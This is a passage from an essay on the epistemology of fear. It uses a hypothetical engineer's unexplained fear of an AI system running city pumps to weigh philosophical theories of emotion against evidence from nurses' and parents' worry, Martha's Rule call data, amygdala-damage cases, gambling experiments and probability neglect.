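This matters when the feared object can argue. Suppose the engineer asks the steward what it is doing, accepts its explanation, and is still afraid. Her fear may be a leftover, like the passenger's. But a steward that was malfunctioning or hiding something might also give a convincing explanation, and then her fear would help protect her because it resists bad arguments as well as good ones. This protection is limited because, as Tappolet notes, a fear that rests on a belief tends to fade when the belief does, as when someone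 learns that a friend has survived an accident. The engineer's fear is more likely to outlast the steward's explanation if it comes from what she has watched the pumps do.

The philosopher Bennett Helm objects to the comparison with illusions. He observes that it isn't irrational to see a half-submerged stick as bent after judging that it is straight, but there does seem to be something irrational about the passenger. Michael Brady adds that she is under rational pressure to change either her fear or her judgment, whereas nobody is under pressure to stop seeing the lines as unequal.

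Brady's explanation is that fear captures attention, so the passenger is, in her own judgment, wasting attention by checking for a danger she has already ruled out. Tappolet objects that this doesn't generalize to boredom, which can also be recalcitrant but lets attention drift away. She prefers an explanation based on the plasticity of emotion: people can't train themselves to see the lines as equal, but they can change what they are disposed to fear, through therapy or by moving to different surroundings. Calling a fear irrational suggests that something may be wrong with the disposition behind it and that the person should try to fix it.

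This answers Helm but somewhat weakens the analogy. People with normal eyesight mostly see the same lines, whereas their fears depend partly on upbringing and training. Two engineers can look at the same screen and react differently, one with fear and the other without. If fear is a kind of perception, one of them is misperceiving, and the theory doesn't identify which.

### "Why are you afraid?"

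Brady's main objection to the perceptual theory starts from the colleague's question to the engineer. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. If someone says that she sees an oak tree, it would normally be odd to ask what justifies her in seeing it as one. Seeing it settles the matter.
2. If someone says that she is afraid of a dog, it makes sense to ask why, and "I just am" is a poor answer.
3. A good answer mentions features of the dog, such as its sharp teeth and short temper.
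4. Those features are what justify believing that the dog is dangerous. The fear was at best a stand-in for them.

On Brady's view, the engineer does not yet have a reason to believe that the steward is dangerous, but her fear is still useful. His example is a person in bed who hears a noise downstairs. Fear makes her listen hard for other noises and try to think of harmless causes, and what she finds out may justify a belief. In the same way, fear should prompt the engineer to check the logs, and the case for taking back the pumps would begin with what she finds there.

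Tappolet accepts that people ask for reasons for fear, but she explains this by the nature of danger. Whether a dog is dangerous depends on its other features, so anyone who wants to know whether fear of it is justified will ask about them. She adds that fear can be accurate, and so can inform someone of a danger, before anyone knows whether it is justified, just as a belief can be true before anyone knows it is true. This seems right, but the engineer also needs to know whether she may rely on her fear tonight.

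Mitchell, in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, offers a counterexample to the claim that it always makes sense to ask why someone feels an emotion. Nobody at a funeral needs to ask the bereaved why they are sad, because anyone who knows the situation already takes the sadness to be justified. Mitchell concedes that most emotions aren't like this and that the question comes up more for fear than for most. To fear something is usually to experience it as dangerous to oneself, so a person can be wrong about the thing and also about her own exposure to it. A house spider, for example, is dangerous to flies but not to the person who fears it. Fear can be wrong in more ways than sight can, so people have more occasion to question it, but it doesn't follow that fear never gets things right or never justifies a belief.

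The engineer fears for the people who depend on the pumps, and she could be wrong both about what the steward is doing and about how that would affect them, so her colleague's question is reasonable. On Mitchell's account, her failure to answer it does not settle whether her fear is one of the good cases.

*The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, by Milona, suggests that perceptual theorists could give a bolder reply and deny that people have reasons for their emotions. On this view, a person is, strictly speaking, always angry for no reason. People talk as if they had reasons for their emotions because emotions are very sensitive to beliefs and choices, which people do have reasons for. Milona allows that this may be a drawback. The view would make the engineer's "I don't know" unremarkable, but it would also mean that the man who feared a blackout because of his horoscope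 had a bad reason only for a belief that led to his fear, and not for the fear itself.

Brady also argues that if fear were a reason to believe there is danger, it would be evidence that it is itself merited. If being dangerous is the same as meriting fear, as D'Arms and Jacobson hold, then someone who takes her fear of a dog as a reason to think the dog dangerous is also taking it as a reason to think her fear merited. Few people would accept a husband's jealousy as evidence that he was right to be jealous.

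Mitchell agrees that someone's being afraid, taken only as a fact about her mind, is no reason to believe anything about the dog. But how the dog appears to her in her fear can be a reason. Often she also experiences her fear as called for by the dog, without separately judging that it is. Some people with a spider phobia lack this experience and feel their repulsion only as something that spiders set off in them.

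She also doesn't need to know which features of the dog call for fear. Mitchell points out that people often recognize a painting as beautiful without being clearly aware of what makes it so, and that critics can later show them. The engineer may likewise recognize that fear is called for before finding out why from the logs. But it is easy to feel that one's fear is called for, as the man with the horoscope presumably did.

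### Does awareness of danger come first?

Kevin Mulligan, Jean Moritz Müller and Olivier Massin reject the perceptual theory in favour of a reactive theory, on which fear is a response to a danger, real or apparent, that the person has already grasped. Massin (2021), in *The reactive theory of emotions*, argues that people's reason for fearing a tiger is that it appears dangerous. A perceptual theorist can't say this, because on her theory the fear is itself the appearance of danger. She has to say that people fear the tiger because of its sharp teeth.

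If Massin is right, fear seems unable to reveal danger. Díaz and Tappolet, in *Reasons for Fear*, set out the argument in order to attack it. Slightly shortened, it goes:

1. People feel fear for reasons.
2. Those reasons are always about danger.
3. A person must be aware of something before it can be her reason.
4. So anyone who is afraid is already aware of danger.
5. Nobody can be made aware of what she is already aware of.
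6. So fear does not make anyone aware of danger.

Díaz and Tappolet concentrate on the second premise. Mulligan and Müller support it by claiming that, in ordinary speech, people commonly explain fear by mentioning danger or threat. To test this, Díaz and Tappolet searched a collection of more than a billion words of American English. Of 175 uses of "afraid because", only 3 were followed by a word such as "danger", "threat", "risk" or "harm". The same was true of 12 of the 630 uses of "afraid of" something "because". People more often mentioned things such as a man roaring at them.

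Reactive theorists reply that these explanations take danger for granted. It sounds odd to say that you are afraid of a dog because of its teeth, but that its teeth don't make it at all dangerous. Díaz and Tappolet answer that this sounds odd because it is hard to make sense of fearing something you judge not to be dangerous, but that you can fear something without having made any judgment about its danger.

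They also surveyed 51 people, each of whom rated two of three statements. One statement was that a cliff edge's being high and slippery gives reasons to be afraid of it. People agreed in 87 of 102 ratings. When asked why, they used words such as "danger" or "risk" in only 25 of those 87 cases. More often they mentioned attacks, falls or getting sick.

These results count against Mulligan and Müller's claim about what people commonly say, but they are much weaker evidence that fear comes before any grasp of danger. Díaz and Tappolet class the explanation that fire "can kill you" as not being about danger. But if danger is a chance of harm, that explanation is about danger even though it doesn't use the word. People may also leave the word out because it is too obvious to mention. Díaz and Tappolet reply that some participants did mention it, but the others may still have thought it obvious.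 They also object that no linguistic evidence could refute the reactive theory if every mention of an attack or a fall counts as a mention of danger. That may be true, but it suggests that studies of speech can't settle the matter.

A better test would compare how well people recognize danger with and without access to their fear. Díaz and Tappolet cite one study along these lines to support the view that emotion contributes to evaluation. In it, Díaz and the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2023) examined alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions. Even a firm result of this kind would not settle whether fear comes before people notice danger, because fear could improve their judgments by making them attend to a danger they had already half noticed.

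In the engineer's case, the two theories are closer than they look. On Massin's theory, she must grasp the danger before she becomes afraid, but she can do this through perception, memory or imagination, without using the concept of danger. If he is right, she can infer from her fear that something about the steward has already struck her as dangerous. Her fear would then resemble what Tappolet, discussing a related objection by Jérôme Dokic and Stéphane Lemaire, calls a red flag attached to information from another source. It would still be useful to her if she hadn't noticed that information.

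### How an unexplained fear can be justified

If the engineer's fear is to support a belief, the fear presumably has to be justified itself. In *Emotional Justification*, Echeverri starts from what he calls the simple view, that awareness of the right features is enough to justify an emotion. Fear of a dog, for example, is justified if it is based on awareness of the dog's big teeth and impulsive behavior. Echeverri thinks this leaves a gap. Some dogs with big teeth are harmless, and some move erratically because they are happy, so someone who went straight from those features to fear would be jumping to conclusions.

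A further belief, that such features amount to danger in these circumstances, could fill the gap. But the person would need a way to learn this that didn't depend on her fear, and then it would be unclear what fear was contributing. Echeverri instead fills the gap with emotional dispositions, which are standing tendencies to respond to certain features with certain emotions. In his example, a zoo visitor calmly judges that a gorilla behind bars is dangerous, then notices that someone has left the cage door open and is afraid. He doesn't need a special sense for danger, because anyone can see an open door, and he is disposed to respond to it with fear.

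Echeverri compares this to expert birdwatching. An expert sees at once that a bird is a canary but may be unable to say which details of shape and color she relied on. A novice who sees the same details has to guess. The expert's training has made her highly reliable about birds, so she isn't jumping to conclusions. Likewise, after fifteen years of watching pumps, the engineer might respond to a pattern in the pressure readings that she could not describe and that no alarm limit covers.

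Feeling no gap is not enough to justify fear, however. A timid person can fear harmless things without feeling one, and Echeverri offers his conditions as necessary for justified fear, not sufficient. A full theory would also have to include a standard for good dispositions, and he suggests that how people acquired them may matter. The engineer acquired her disposition largely while human operators ran the pumps, so it may not carry over to a steward.

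An expert's fear can also be right only by luck, as the horoscope reader's was. Echeverri imagines Carlos, who keeps shaking at a small spider in his bathroom even though his therapist has told him that most spiders in New York City are harmless. The spider is venomous, but Carlos has good reason to think it harmless and no reason to think otherwise. If the engineer had equally good reason to trust the steward, her fear would be unjustified, like his, even if the steward were about to fail.

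Echeverri's last version of the zoo case supports Paytas's point that people can recognize danger without fear. A keeper who has fed the gorilla since it was young sees the open door, stays calm, and rushes to close it before someone gets hurt.

### What the alarm is worth to other people

The engineer's supervisor has a different problem, because he is not afraid. If Mitchell is right, the engineer's reason for believing that the steward is dangerous is how it appears to her, and she can't share that appearance with him. He has only the fact that she is afraid, which Mitchell agrees is not by itself a reason to believe there is danger.

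Her fear can become a reason for the supervisor to believe there is danger if he knows more about her. A smoke alarm would mean nothing to someone who didn't know what usually sets it off. If he knows that she has been alarmed four times in fifteen years, and that a fault turned up three of those times, then her alarm tonight is a reason for him to believe that something is wrong. Brady's worry about circularity doesn't arise, because the supervisor is relying on a record of faults that other people confirmed, rather than treating her fear as evidence of its own accuracy.

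Some animals rely on one another's fear without checking whether it is justified. Tappolet reports that young rhesus monkeys come to fear snakes only after seeing other monkeys react to snakes with fear. This works well as long as the older monkeys fear dangerous things. If they feared something harmless, the young might learn that fear too.

The supervisor can ask the engineer what she was looking at when the fear began, and whether anything else might explain it. Díaz and Tappolet give the example of someone who is afraid of a neighbor's dog because he forgot to take his anti-anxiety medication. That explains his fear but gives nobody a reason to avoid the dog. If the engineer has slept badly all week, her alarm is weaker evidence of danger, but it is still evidence. The supervisor can also show the same screen to a second experienced engineer without mentioning the first one's fear. If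 the second engineer becomes uneasy too, her reaction is better evidence than if she had picked up the fear from her colleague.

"I don't know why" doesn't prove that she has noticed nothing, since an expert birdwatcher might say the same. But because she can't point to something he could check, such as a pressure reading, he has to depend on how reliable she is. He has good reason to start looking for the cause at once and to keep asking her questions as he does, because she may recognize it when someone shows it to her. Whether he should also take the pumps back in the meantime depends on how quickly harm could come and how much harm the switch itself might do.

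Echeverri uses a car's fuel gauge to illustrate a belief that rests on other beliefs. A driver who sees the needle on "empty" is justified in thinking that the tank is empty only because she is justified in thinking that the gauge reads "empty" and has some reason to trust it, such as a history of accurate readings. Fear could justify a belief in the same way, even if Brady and the reactive theorists are right that it is never a basic reason for belief. The engineer's alarm might accompany real faults so regularly that her colleagues would be foolish to ignore it.

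The perceptual theory could also be true of a fear that is nearly always wrong. Tappolet herself doubts that emotions are reliable signs, writing that they misfire "more often than not" and that people fear many innocuous things. She gives no count, and a figure for human fear in general would be a poor guide to an experienced engineer's fears about her own work. To find out how far to trust the engineer's fear, someone has to record when she was afraid, when she was not, and what happened next, as researchers have done with worried nurses and parents.

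## Does alarm detect danger that calm assessment misses?

Hospitals keep better records of alarm and its outcomes than almost any other institution. Nurses and families worry about patients, staff regularly measure those patients' pulse and breathing, and it usually becomes clear within days who was getting worse. Many hospitals combine the measurements into an early warning score, which gives points for abnormal readings and triggers a review by senior staff once the total passes a threshold. The score is a fair stand-in for calm assessment because it doesn't depend on how frightened anyone is. Researchers can therefore test whether worry identifies deteriorating patients whom the score misses.

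### Worried nurses

*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) reports a Mayo Clinic study in which nurses on four adult wards rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and whenever their worry changed. A rating of 0 or 1 meant that the nurse did not think the patient was deteriorating. Ratings of 2 to 4 meant that the nurse did, with increasing worry or certainty. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift) and 169 serious events: 86 calls to a rapid response team, 76 transfers to intensive care and 7 resuscitations.

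The nurses flagged 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers who had never met the patient and did not know the nurse's rating read the records of each case. The researchers told them that some cases were controls, so that they wouldn't simply agree with the nurse. At least two of the three confirmed a deterioration in 380 cases, or 77%.

The ratings also predicted transfers to intensive care. On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of needing one. In the day after a rating of 3 or 4 the chance was 2.6%, and after a 4 it was 5.8%. A rating of 3 or 4 was 17.8 times as likely when a transfer followed within a day as when none did, and a 4 was 40.4 times as likely (these figures are called likelihood ratios). If someone picked at random one patient who went to intensive care within a day and one who did not, the patient who went would have the higher rating 92% to 96% of the time,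 counting ties as half. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that most published early warning scores do worse, though this compares figures from different studies rather than results on the same patients.

Even after the highest rating, about 94 patients in 100 did not go to intensive care the next day. That is compatible with the reviewers' 77%, because many patients get worse without needing intensive care. But how accurate an alarm seems depends heavily on which outcomes count as confirming it. A hospital that counted a nurse's worry as false whenever her patient stayed on the ward would conclude that its nurses were nearly always wrong.

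Worry can also cause the event that seems to confirm it. Within a day of a rating of 4, someone called the rapid response team in 63% of cases, and nurses make some of those calls. Transfer to intensive care is a better test because a nurse can't send a patient there on her own, although she can get a doctor to look. But a doctor who comes early and treats the patient can prevent the transfer, which makes the worry look mistaken. Nurses nearly always phoned a doctor or other clinician after raising a rating to 4, but that person came to the bedside in only 43% of cases.

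For 611 patient-shifts, the senior nurse in charge of the ward also rated the patient. The two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. They would have agreed often by chance alone, because nurses rated the great majority of patients as "not deteriorating".

In *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed 18 studies and reduced 170 descriptions of what worried nurses to 37 signs under ten headings. Some are early or slight versions of what the score measures, such as noisy breathing or skin a bit paler than the day before. Others, such as restlessness, new pain or a stalled recovery, are missing from most scores. Patients sometimes reported a feeling of impending doom. Nurses mentioned a look in the patient's eyes, and some could say only that they knew something was wrong.

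So part of what nurses call intuition is observation that they can put into words with help, and Douw and colleagues offer their ten headings for roughly this purpose. A similar list of what has worried other engineers might help the one who can't say why she fears the steward.

The review also found that worry often came before any change in vital signs, but most of the evidence was retrospective. A nurse whose patient collapsed may remember worrying the day before, and forget the ten other patients who worried her but went home safely. The Mayo study avoids this problem because nurses recorded their worry before anyone knew the outcome.

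Romero-Brufau and colleagues could not tell how much of the nurses' accuracy came from intuition and how much from deliberate analysis. They also did not measure fear. A nurse who writes "3" on a form to rate her worry may be calm and making a judgment with little feeling in it. Worry is also milder than the fear of people whose city has lost power, and it would be rash to assume that accuracy holds as the feeling gets stronger.

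In nursing, the strongest fear is often about something other than the patient's condition. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, analyzed 22 articles and concluded that worry reflects a nurse's knowledge of her patient. In their account, fear is mainly a reason nurses stay silent. Nurses fear making the wrong decision or expect doctors to dismiss them, so some wait. In one study they cite, many nurses did not call the rapid response team even though they were concerned and knew the patient met the criteria. Punishing false alarms would add to that fear without making nurses' worry any better at identifying sick patients.

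### Worried parents

Parents are a harder test than nurses because most have no medical training and many are badly frightened. In 2020, staff at a Melbourne hospital began asking the adult with each child, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" They asked before every set of vital signs taken after triage (the first sorting of patients by urgency) and followed up each "yes" to check that the worry was about the child's condition. Over 26 months, children made 73,845 eligible visits to the emergency department, and staff recorded at least one answer in 24,239 of them.

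*When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 6.9% of children whose caregivers voiced concern went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of those with no recorded concern. In the first group, 1.1% needed mechanical ventilation, compared with 0.2% in the second. Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health is hard to beat* reports that children of worried parents were around four times more likely to need intensive care.

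The fourfold figure does not show that parents noticed anything the staff had missed. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain's *Parents' intuition helps anticipate the severity of illness in hospitalised children* (2025), Bernardino Oliva Fanlo, a family doctor who studies hunches in medicine, pointed out that the worried parents' children also had worse vital signs. Some parents may have become afraid because of what the monitors showed, and if so, their fear gave the staff no new information.

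The researchers therefore compared children who were alike in age, triage category, abnormal vital signs and several other respects. *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, an appraisal on Don't Forget the Bubbles, a website for children's doctors, reports that a caregiver's worry was associated with 4.04 times the odds of intensive care before this adjustment and 1.72 times the odds after it (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 2.11). Worry had no clear link with death, which was too rare to study well.

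Much of the raw difference, then, reflects things the staff already knew, but some of it does not. *Caregiver Concern Can Be Key to Identifying Critical Illness in Hospitalized Children* (Gotkine, 2025) gives adjusted odds ratios of 1.26 for an abnormal breathing rate and 1.12 for an abnormal heart rate. A parent's worry was a stronger sign than either of these alone, though not necessarily stronger than all the vital signs together. However, the researchers did not adjust for chronic illness. Parents of a child with a serious heart condition probably worry sooner, and doctors probably send such a child to intensive care sooner, whether or not the parents have noticed anything new.

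The timing is more direct evidence that parents sometimes see trouble first. In 1,898 cases where a child had both a worried caregiver and abnormal vital signs, the worry came first 19% of the time, by a median of 7.3 hours. In the rest, the abnormal reading came first or at the same time. When the worry did come first, a rule that made parents wait until they were calmer would have used up that lead. The delay could matter a great deal, because sepsis and acute respiratory failure, two common causes of sudden decline, kill more patients when treatment is late, as Romero-Brufau and colleagues note.

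Don't Forget the Bubbles calls the families selective, because under 5% of the nearly 190,000 recorded answers were "yes". That percentage slightly overstates how selective they were, because staff asked each family about eight times on average, and 4,721 families, almost one in five, said yes at least once.

Some families said nothing when they had cause to. If the group with no recorded concern consists of the other 19,518 children whose caregivers answered the question, then about 330 children of worried caregivers went to intensive care, and so did about 350 children whose caregivers never reported worry. On those numbers, the likelihood ratio for a caregiver's worry was about 2.6, far below the nurses' 17.8, though the nurses were predicting the next 24 hours and the caregivers' figure covers the whole hospital stay. Worry of this kind is a useful addition to measurement but would be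 a poor replacement for it.

The same hospital network has since put the question to patients over 65 and the people who came with them. Park, Crabtree and colleagues (2026), in *Patient or caregiver concerns for clinical deterioration are associated with critical illness*, studied 32,962 visits. Someone voiced concern in 4,242 of them. After adjustment, the odds of intensive care were only 1.21 times as high when someone had voiced concern, and the odds of dying in hospital were 1.44 times as high. Death may be the better measure for this group. The older the patients were, the less often they went to intensive care and the more often they died, which suggests that doctors do not send every dying patient to intensive care.

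### Martha's Rule

Patients and families in England can now phone to demand a prompt review when they are worried, rather than waiting for staff to ask, as in Melbourne. Such a call fits the definition of alarm better than a rating on a form.

Martha Mills was thirteen when she injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. She developed sepsis in hospital and died in 2021. Her family had told staff that she was getting worse, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. NHS England's *Martha's Rule* describes the health service's response. Staff ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse. Patients, families and staff who think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding can call for a rapid review by a different team. A call leads to a review, not to any particular treatment, so the scheme could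 be a model for override rules.

NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026.

| Who called | Calls | About acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families and carers | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

About two-thirds of the calls were not about the emergency the rule is meant to catch. Of the 4,336 calls that were about it, 574 led to a transfer to intensive or specialist care, 1,930 led to some other change in treatment, and 1,832 ended with advice alone. Fewer than one in five of all calls therefore led to a transfer or another change in treatment for a deteriorating patient.

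Of the 9,145 calls that did not concern acute deterioration, 3,340 raised another clinical matter, such as a delayed test or a problem with medication, and 3,360 were about poor communication. Many of these callers had a real complaint but rang the wrong number, so it would be wrong to class their calls as panic. Someone who has waited two days for a scan and can't find out why may not know whether the delay is dangerous.

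Staff calls were twice as likely as family calls to concern acute deterioration. But families called five times as often, and they made 2,814 of the 4,336 calls about deterioration, or 65%. Taking calls only from staff would reduce wasted reviews, but it would exclude those family calls. Responding to families also seems to add little work. Hospitals in England admit about 1.5 million patients a month, and the line received 1,180 calls in March 2026, though some wards did not yet have it.

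From June 2025, hospitals also recorded what the early warning score had been before each call. Of the 2,255 calls about acute deterioration with a recorded score, 1,816 (81%) had a score that would not have triggered a review. More than two-thirds of those 1,816 calls led to a change in care, with 254 leading to transfers and 994 to other changes in treatment.

This is the most direct evidence that alarm can find danger that calm measurement misses, but the 81% is a share of calls, not of deteriorating patients. When a patient's score passes the threshold, a review should follow anyway, so the family has less reason to call. The calls therefore come disproportionately from cases that the score did not catch. The figures omit patients whom the score caught and nobody called about, and patients whom both the score and the people around them missed, so nobody can work out from them what proportion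 of deteriorations either method detects. NHS England warns that it did not collect the data for statistical comparisons of escalation tools.

There is no control group either. Some of the 994 patients whose treatment changed might have received the same antibiotics two hours later on the ordinary ward round. Doctors may also have made some changes out of caution because a family was frightened. The reviewing teams knew why they had been called, unlike the Mayo reviewers, who did not know the nurses' ratings, and this may have made them look harder for something to fix.

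Later releases show similar figures. By May 2026 there had been 16,160 calls, 31% of them about acute deterioration, and the score would have missed 82% of the deteriorations for which hospitals had recorded a score. NHS England's totals had reached 19,177 calls by July 2026, including 5,660 (about 30%) for acute deterioration, according to the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper in *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026).

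NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme July 2025* (2025) reported a higher share, 41% of the first 5,583 calls. The share may have fallen because people raise more needless alarms as a phone line becomes better known. But the number of hospital sites in the scheme also rose by about half in the meantime, and NHS England's *Martha’s Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing one release with another. Even if the fall is real, the line was finding more deteriorating patients in total, though it took more reviews to find each one.

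### A woman who feels little fear

Hospital records show what worried people notice, but not what the same people would have noticed without the worry, because nobody can switch off a nurse's worry for a shift. Brain damage occasionally has an effect similar to switching it off.

A woman whom researchers call S.M. lost both amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain that contribute to fear, to a rare genetic disease. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her (*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, 2011). She had told them she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them, but in an exotic pet shop she picked up a snake and repeatedly asked to touch larger ones that the shop assistant had said were dangerous. She walked ahead of the group through a haunted house, laughing at the actors who jumped out at her. She felt almost no fear during horror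 films, though other films evoked other emotions.

S.M. knew that snakes can bite. Her case therefore supports Paytas's claim that people can recognize danger without fear, but it also suggests that this recognition may do little to keep them safe. She had been threatened at knifepoint and gunpoint, and had nearly died in an assault. Feinstein and colleagues report that she behaved without desperation or urgency in such situations. The day after a man held a knife to her throat in a park, she walked past the same park. The researchers suggest that her trouble detecting and avoiding threats helps explain why she encountered so many.

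S.M.'s case alone can't settle the point. She lived in a poor area with a lot of crime, where a fearful person might also have met violence. Besides impairing her feeling of fear, her condition makes it hard for her to recognize fear in other people's faces, and that alone might lead her into trouble.

She is not wholly fearless either. In *Fear and Panic in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Damage* (2013), Feinstein and colleagues had S.M. and two other patients with similar damage inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. All three had panic attacks. So the brain can produce panic without the amygdala, which seems to matter most for fear of outside threats, such as the fear that might have kept S.M. away from the man with the knife.

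### Cards and coins

Researchers have used gambling games to study emotion and risk in more people and under tighter control. The best known is the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues introduced in 1994. A player draws cards from four decks without being told how their wins and losses differ. In two of the decks, every card pays $100, but some also carry heavy losses, so ten cards lose $250 on average. Cards in the other two decks pay only $50, but the losses are smaller, so ten cards gain $250 on average.

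In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues measured how much players sweated before each card draw and periodically asked them what they thought was going on. The ten healthy players began to sweat more before reaching for a bad deck, and to avoid the bad decks, before they could say what was wrong with those decks. Six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps link emotion to decisions, never showed the early sweating and kept choosing badly. Three of these patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but still drew from them.

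Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is that people who have lost by choosing an option develop a bodily reaction to it, which steers them away from it, sometimes before they know why.

Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, asked players more precise questions and found that those who chose well could nearly always report knowledge that justified their choices. Bechara's questions had been too vague to reveal this knowledge. Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the payments so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before choosing the good decks but still chose them, so the sweating may reflect the size of the possible wins and losses rather than which deck is worse.

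Fellows and Farah (2005) suggested that the patients may fail because they have trouble changing their minds, not because they lack a warning. In the original game the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players have to form a preference and then reverse it. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people.

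The Iowa task therefore does not establish that feeling comes before knowledge. Emotion may still help people act on what they know, which would fit the three patients who understood the decks and kept losing. But the evidence that nurses notice things before they can explain them is now better than the evidence from the Iowa task, which once seemed to explain how they do it.

Feeling did harm in another game, described in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005). Each player received $20 and played twenty rounds. In each round, the player could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. Losing cost the dollar, and winning returned $2.50. A dollar bet was therefore worth $1.25 on average, so the best policy was to bet every time. A player who did so had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

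Fifteen players with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in 84% of rounds and finished with $25.70 on average, while healthy players bet in 58% and finished with $22.80. Patients whose brain damage lay elsewhere behaved much like the healthy players, so brain damage in general did not explain the difference. The gap was widest just after a lost toss, when healthy players bet about 40% of the time and the patients with emotion-related damage about 85%.

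A defender of an override filter can fairly cite this result. The healthy players became more cautious after losing a dollar and earned less as a result. A rule that made them wait a few minutes after each loss might have helped them earn more.

But the players knew the odds exactly, and one coin toss had no bearing on the next, so there was nothing for fear to detect after a loss. In the card game, a heavy loss is evidence about the deck it came from, and a player who dismisses it ignores useful information. A blackout resembles the card game in this respect, since a steward that cuts off a city has given residents evidence about itself, though they may misread it. The stakes differ as well. Nobody in Shiv's experiment could lose more than $20, and a person can safely ignore a bad feeling about a long run of small, favorable bets, but not if one loss would end the game.

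### When to trust a hunch

These results can be consistent if fear is reliable in some settings and unreliable in others. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman had spent their careers on opposite sides of a similar dispute about intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders and other experts whose quick judgments were often excellent, while Kahneman had studied experts whose confident predictions were little better than chance. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they asked when an intuition should be believed and found that they agreed.

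Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues predict what happens, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and nursing often meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein mention nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Stock picking and long-range political forecasting fail the first condition, and no amount of experience makes up for that. A person's confidence is a poor guide in either setting, because people can be just as confident where there was nothing to learn.

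Neither calm nor fear is one of the conditions. A frightened nurse may meet them, while a relaxed stock picker doesn't. They give no reason to trust a crowd that has never faced a similar danger, which is a recurring problem in public panics.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that ward nurses meet both conditions, because they watch patients closely for hours and soon find out what happens to them. Their data modestly support this. Reviewers confirmed 79% of the deteriorations flagged by nurses with at least a year's experience, and 68% of those flagged by newer nurses. The difference is barely statistically significant, and newer nurses may differ in other ways, such as which patients they look after.

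Few parents have ever seen a child with sepsis, but they meet the second condition for a narrower skill. They have had years of practice at judging how their own child behaves when tired, hungry or mildly ill, and every ordinary cold has given them a chance to learn from their mistakes. Oliva Fanlo makes a similar point when he calls a mother the best specialist in her particular child. Her expertise lets her recognize unusual behavior but not interpret it, which may be why parents' worry predicts intensive care less well than nurses' does.

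Feedback can also mislead, even when it is quick. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who kept correctly predicting which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

An alarm that brings help has the opposite problem. Suppose a nurse calls the rapid response team, the team gives antibiotics, and the patient is well by morning. The nurse may never learn whether she caught an infection early or called six people unnecessarily, and if colleagues complain about the call, their complaints are the only feedback she gets. The reviewers in the Mayo study could have told her, because they judged whether the patient had been deteriorating when the nurse raised the alarm, regardless of what happened afterwards.

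## Do frightened publics and governments decide worse, and does waiting help?

Nurses and pump engineers learn from practice which of their worries to trust. Hardly anyone gets that practice with terrorist attacks, nuclear alerts or the breakdown of an AI steward, yet voters and officials have to make decisions about such dangers, often while afraid. The case for waiting for fear to subside before deciding is strongest for these dangers. It rests on experiments in which strong feeling seems to make people ignore probability, and on episodes in which frightened people made themselves less safe.

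### When the odds stop mattering

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) describes a tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. He thinks this tendency is strongest when the outcome arouses strong emotion. A resident who vividly imagines the hospital losing power might demand the same precautions whether the chance was one in a hundred or one in a million.

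Sunstein's clearest evidence is an experiment in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). People said how much they would pay to get out of an imaginary study. For some, the study carried a chance of a $20 penalty, and for others a chance of a short, painful electric shock. The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10.

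Sunstein then asked roughly 100 law students to state the maximum they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. Some read only that the arsenic posed a cancer risk, while others also read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful.

| Risk | Plain description: median (mean) | Gruesome description: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 ($194) | $100 ($241) |
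| 1 in 1,000,000 | $25 ($71) | $100 ($133) |

The medians fit his prediction neatly. But each group had only about 25 students, who chose from a list of seven amounts, so a median could move a long way if a few students picked the next amount. The means differ less. A tenfold increase in risk multiplied the average payment by 2.7 with the plain description and by 1.8 with the gruesome one. Paying more to avoid a more painful death is also not a mistake.

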